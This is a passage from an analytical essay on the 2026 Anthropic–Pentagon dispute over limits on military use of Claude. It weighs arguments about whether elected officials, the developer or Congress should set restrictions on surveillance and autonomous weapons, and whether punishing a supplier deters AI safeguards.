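Enforcement is difficult in either case, because the work is secret. Someone the Pentagon had illegally compiled a profile of would have to find out before suing, and a court might still require proof of harm. But government auditors and the intelligence committees have people with security clearances who can ask to see classified programs, a right Anthropic did not have on the Pentagon's networks.

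A contract can set limits faster than legislation can. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new surveillance wording within days of the public backlash, while the Senate committee's rules had still not received a final vote six months after the committee approved them. A developer can also train its model to refuse forbidden tasks, which may stop some breaches that no auditor would notice.

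## Who should set the limits on military use of AI?

Most people in this debate accept that Anthropic may refuse to sell Claude for some uses, and that the Pentagon may then buy from another company. They disagree about what should happen once the military depends on a model, and about whether a defense secretary and a chief executive should settle the limits between themselves.

### The case for elected officials

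In February Michael told reporters that Anthropic's restrictions were "not democratic". He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies turn them into rules, so no single company should add its own policies on top, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Americans who dislike how the military uses AI can vote against the president's party, but they have no such power over Amodei.

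The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the think tank that backed the government in the Washington case, makes a more careful version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026) says in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that the military can't leave operational control to a "private permission structure".

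Ma reports that when Michael learned Anthropic had asked about the Maduro raid, he wondered what would happen if the software went down during the next such operation, or if a guardrail or a refusal got in the way. But an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't make a model any less likely to crash or refuse.

In a better example, he asked what a commander should do when a swarm of drones is approaching a base too fast for people to react. If 60 drones will arrive within 90 seconds and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve 18 shots, which leaves 42 drones. If the Pentagon had accepted and followed Anthropic's terms, it couldn't have let Claude take over the firing, and the people on the base might have died because of a supplier's rule. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the dispute over autonomous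 weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense program, which would face the same shortage of time.

One reply is that the Pentagon would know about the rule years before any attack and could defend the base with another system. Militaries had automated systems that could shoot down incoming missiles long before language models existed.

### Is a refusal to sell a veto?

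Anthropic's refusal prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for two purposes, but not from using another company's model for them. KVIA quotes the former judges who supported the company as writing, "No one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic." Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) summarizes a brief in which former national security officials argued that Anthropic may configure its product as it likes for lawful uses, and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy it.

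*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is the recent academic paper closest to the Pentagon's view. It treats policy on autonomous weapons as a question "for governments and democracies, not vendors", and describes the dispute as a clash between a company's usage policy and the state's right to determine what is lawful. But Anthropic never claimed to determine what is lawful, and a government can decide that a use is legal without gaining a right to any particular company's help.

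Thayer's point about embedded products is harder to answer, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's supporters. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that companies can't simply uninstall Claude, because they have used it to write code at every level of their products and often can't tell which lines it wrote. The trade associations wanted to show how much harm the ban did, but their account also shows why a customer in that position can't easily drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

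How much this should count against the supplier depends on when it announced its terms. If a company sold the Army a planning tool, waited two years until every headquarters relied on it, and then forbade its use in offensive operations, the Army would have good reason to feel trapped. Anthropic did nearly the opposite. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the government accepted the company's restrictions when it awarded the $200 million agreement in July 2025. The Pentagon changed its own terms the following January.

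The government also had ways to protect itself. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier that the government can overrule in an emergency has little veto power. For longer-term protection, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends designing military systems so that the government can replace the model inside them, which would deal with the dependence whatever the supplier's terms were.

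Another weakness of the democratic argument is that it supports Congress's authority more than the Pentagon's. Michael began his own account with Congress writing bills, and Lawfare takes this as an acknowledgment that Congress should set the rules. Congress hasn't voted to let the military profile a million Americans from purchased data, so when Hegseth applies "any lawful use" there, he is making new policy too. Unlike Amodei, he answers to an elected president, but voters can't judge classified uses they never hear about.

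### The case for the developer

Amodei argues that Anthropic should have a say mainly because it knows its product. He told CBS News that, for now, "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line" (quoted in Pirate Wires). In its March complaint, Anthropic says it was punished for holding to its judgment that Claude can't safely or reliably do either of the two jobs it forbids. A ladder maker that knows its ladders buckle at 150 kilograms should say so, and it wouldn't be arrogant to refuse to sell one to a customer who plans to put 200 kilograms on it.

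Some academic work supports building limits into the product as well as the contract. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) looks at systems such as Lavender, which the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants, and Flock Safety's license plate readers. Users neglected or easily bypassed the rules for operating them. The paper advises developers to assume that governments will find new purposes for their systems and design them to resist misuse. This is sensible advice for dealing with untrustworthy users, but safeguards that users can't bypass are also the most likely to block a soldier who has a legitimate need for the system.

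Anthropic's knowledge was also limited, since it had never tested Claude for either forbidden use and couldn't see what the military did with the model on classified networks. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said she didn't understand how Anthropic would monitor its ban on mass surveillance. Claude might be running inside the software of license plate companies or data brokers without anyone having asked it to spy.

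How much privacy Americans should give up to catch spies is a question about values, and knowing how a model works doesn't answer it. Anthropic's engineers can explain that profiling a million people has become cheap, but they have no more authority than other citizens on whether the government should do it. They can still make the public aware of the issue, which is why the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology stressed the importance of Anthropic's advocacy in their brief.

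Most of the briefs for Anthropic don't argue that a developer should set military policy. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen retired senior officers and former service secretaries objected to the misuse of national security powers as "retribution" against a company. They also worried that the military would lose access to good technology. Someone could hold both views and still want the Pentagon to buy only models without restrictions. Catholic theologians went further and endorsed the restrictions themselves, describing such boundaries as "caution, not defiance". OpenAI and Google employees also endorsed them.

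A coalition of free speech groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, argued that Claude's answers express Anthropic's choices, so forcing Claude to say things the company doesn't want it to say is compelled speech. This is a serious objection to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have left Anthropic no choice, but a much weaker one to a contract term. When the Army orders a training manual, it can specify the contents, and a publisher that dislikes them can turn down the job.

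### Who holds the developer to account?

Some of Anthropic's critics dislike the Pentagon's position just as much. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits the company with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but doubts that a company's private constitution is a legitimate source of rules. The paper also notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the constitution it published for Claude doesn't govern military deployments. The public therefore can't learn from it how the company expects Claude to behave on a classified network.

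A company can also change its own limits. On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic released a new version of its general safety policy. The new version loosened an earlier pledge not to train new models unless the company could guarantee safety measures in advance, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic kept its two military restrictions, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it from dropping them too.

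*Pathways to AGI* (2026) says it is unclear whether Anthropic refused out of principle, to improve its commercial position or to get a better deal. The company's motive affects how far anyone should rely on the restrictions, but not whether they are wise. A company that refused for commercial reasons may accept the same terms when the market changes.

Others think the restrictions are far too modest. Small Wars Journal calls them "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) argues that both sides' standards are too low, since a decade of research suggests that people exercise less moral judgment as they rely more on an AI system's authority. It concludes that language models should probably be kept well away from targeting decisions for now. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other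 groups filed a brief in California supporting neither party. The groups argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude is already illegal because it doesn't leave people enough time to judge whether each target is lawful, and they accused both parties of war crimes. Neither court adopted this argument. People in Iran had no vote in US elections and no seat on Anthropic's board, so a negotiation between the two sides was unlikely to produce a rule for their benefit.

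In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a useful test for people who readily side with Anthropic against Trump. He imagines a different president in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be able to drop xAI, and many of Anthropic's admirers would presumably agree. By the same reasoning, Hegseth could drop Anthropic, and the 2029 president could not order every defense contractor to boycott xAI.

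### The case for Congress

Rozenshtein thinks Congress should decide, as do many specialists who disagree about other things. Rosen, who directs a program on cyber and technology policy at Oxford, argues that contracts can't replace proper governance and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is only internal policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that Congress should settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. He thinks the dispute showed the limits of relying on a company to enforce constitutional and legal restrictions on the military. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, also argues that Congress should decide.

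Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains why a contract is a weak place to put such limits. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and can only claim money later. The 2025 AI agreements were "other transactions", a flexible kind of deal for prototypes that falls outside the ordinary contract rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may have a right to terminate, but Tillipman writes that by the time it uses that right, the surveillance has already happened.

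A statute would cover every supplier's model, but Congress has been slow, and its unfinished defense bill contains little on surveillance. Congress also has trouble overseeing secret programs. Toh replies that members needn't wait for a new law. They can already ask what AI the military used, and with what safeguards, when they investigate operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* recommends using procurement to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements while a system is still being designed. This can fit with Tillipman's argument, since she objects to two parties inventing the rules in private, whereas a government that already has public rules can use contracts to carry them out. It would need enough experienced staff to do so. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, retirements, buyouts and cuts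 are shrinking the Pentagon's procurement workforce just as Hegseth's AI strategy gives officials more power to waive requirements.

Congress could make a bad choice, such as expressly allowing the military to profile Americans in bulk. The democratic objection to Anthropic's surveillance restriction would then be much stronger, because elected representatives would have considered the question. Anthropic could still decline to take part. A law that permits something limits what the government may do, and a company can keep to a stricter limit if it accepts losing the contract.

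Congress would also have to write rules that address the speed of AI-assisted war, which CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes as a more fundamental problem than the dispute between AI developers and the Department of Defense.

### Aircraft, licenses and trained models

The Pentagon's supporters think, roughly, that "we wouldn't want Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then telling" it where to fly, a comparison Rozenshtein himself uses. The comparison is good in some ways, since Anthropic can no more control a model it has delivered to a classified network than Lockheed can control a jet it has sold.

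Aircraft makers do limit their customers, though. Trope describes a 2006 report by government auditors, which found that the Army and Air Force had trouble maintaining several systems, including the C-17, the C-130J and the F-22 stealth fighter, because they had not acquired rights to the necessary technical data. Without those rights, the military may have to return to the manufacturer for repairs and upgrades, whatever it charges. These limits can keep planes on the ground, but they exist to protect a company's designs and income, not to restrict which missions the military flies.

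Software licenses are a closer comparison. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that suppliers restrict what the government does with their products "all the time". For more than 30 years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and when an agency buys AI that way, the starting point is the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy. So it wasn't outlandish for Anthropic to have restrictions. But this doesn't show that the Pentagon had to accept them, because everything in a prototype agreement is negotiable.

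Both comparisons leave out that a model does some of the reasoning. Unlike an F-35, Claude can suggest targets, and its training affects which ones it suggests, so its developer has some influence over targeting even if the contract contains no restrictions. The Pentagon can fairly cite this as a reason to watch AI suppliers more closely than aircraft makers. This influence also makes it reasonable for a developer to feel more responsible for the result.

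In this respect Claude is more like a hired specialist. If a translator tells the Army before signing a contract that she won't work on interrogations, the Army can hire her for other work or find someone else. It has no reason to call her a saboteur, though it would have a real grievance if she waited until she was in the interrogation room to say so.

| Comparison | How Claude is similar | How Claude differs |
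|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | It runs without its maker after delivery | It can suggest targets or decline a task |
| Repair data for a jet | The buyer relies on the maker for improvements | The restrictions concern what the buyer does, not who does the repairs |
| Software license | The seller's terms forbid some lawful uses | Most software doesn't refuse an instruction because of what the user wants to achieve |
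| Hired specialist | It makes judgments and may decline | It can't be questioned under oath or held responsible for a mistake |

OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the classified service, which would make it more like a satellite company that can cut the signal.

### Will punishment deter safeguards?

Seventeen former senior national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", MeriTalk reports. TechNet and its fellow trade associations expect technology companies to reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk, while Tillipman expects companies to accept whatever terms the government demands. These two predictions partly conflict, since a company that stops selling to the Pentagon has no need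 to weaken its safeguards to satisfy it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and values its restrictions at $500 million a year in reputation and recruitment. If refusing the Pentagon's terms costs it only the contract, it will refuse. But if a designation also drives away defense contractors that pay it $1 billion a year, refusing costs $1.1 billion a year, and it will probably sign.

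No study appears to measure whether any of this has happened. The closest academic work from 2026, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is theoretical and isn't about defense. In it, a developer supplies a model to other companies, and both the developer and these customers can spend money to make the model safer. The developer earns access fees and pays for running the model and for its own safety work. The customers bear the costs of accidents, because the paper assumes that accidents don't expose the developer to liability or damage its reputation. A developer in that position has a financial reason to invest in safety only if doing so makes the model more valuable to customers.

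In the Pentagon's case, this suggests that punishment would affect some safeguards much more than others. The military suffers when a model makes mistakes, so it should be willing to pay for reliability. Michael said as much when he told reporters "We want guardrails", as long as they are "tuned for military applications". But a restriction on what a model may be used for makes it less valuable to a customer that wants the freedom to use it that way. Developers would therefore have good reason to keep working on accuracy and to drop limits like Anthropic's.

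The terms that other developers accepted only loosely fit the claim that fear of a designation led companies to give up restrictions. OpenAI obtained stricter wording on surveillance after the ban, and xAI had signed before it. Hegseth had also demanded "any lawful use" terms in January, so companies might have given up restrictions just to keep their contracts.

Anthropic's later success makes its dispute with the Pentagon a poor warning to other companies. It went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion. Michael said on television the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk, Freedom Bunker reports. A large competitor could conclude that it could survive defying the Pentagon, but a startup with one big government customer could not.

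Developers may also respond by disclosing less about their training and safeguards. Anthropic's openness about its training didn't help it in the D.C. Circuit, so a developer that wants to keep a safeguard now has a reason not to publicize it. The Pentagon would then know less about the models it buys, although it says it wants to know more.

### Does one company's restraint achieve anything?

Rozenshtein predicted a week before the ban that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". Altman seemed to agree. According to Tillipman, he told OpenAI's staff in early March that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

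An invented scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle strategic choices, shows why restraint is hard to sustain. Two developers must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards against criminals or quietly loosen them. If both are strict, each does fairly well. If only one is strict, its risky customers move to the other, the danger to the world remains high, and the strict company gets the worst result. Each developer therefore gains by loosening its safeguards, whatever the other does. Both may end up doing so, even though each would have preferred that both be strict.

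The scenario resembles the Pentagon's position as a buyer with several suppliers, and the Pentagon did replace Claude within months. This shows only that other companies would supply models on its terms. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any of those models for mass domestic surveillance or in a fully autonomous weapon, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's refusal prevented such a use, delayed it or only shifted it to another company's model.

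The scenario also leaves out that a strict company can gain customers, as Anthropic did in 2026 when a boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of the app store. The backlash then led OpenAI to ask for its new language on purchased data. If that language holds, Anthropic's refusal helped put a limit on a competitor's model after Anthropic had lost the contract. This result is fragile because the Pentagon can renegotiate, but it still has some value.

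One company's restraint works best when its model is much better than the alternatives, because the buyer then has to wait or accept a worse one. Restraint would work better still if every leading developer refused the same use, which is roughly what Google and OpenAI employees asked for in their open letter. Even then, the Pentagon could use a model that anyone can download and run, and would lose only the difference in quality.

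The theologians' reason for supporting Anthropic doesn't depend on results, so none of this affects it. In the same way, a doctor might refuse to take part in an execution because she doesn't want to be the one who does it, even though she knows the prison may find someone else.
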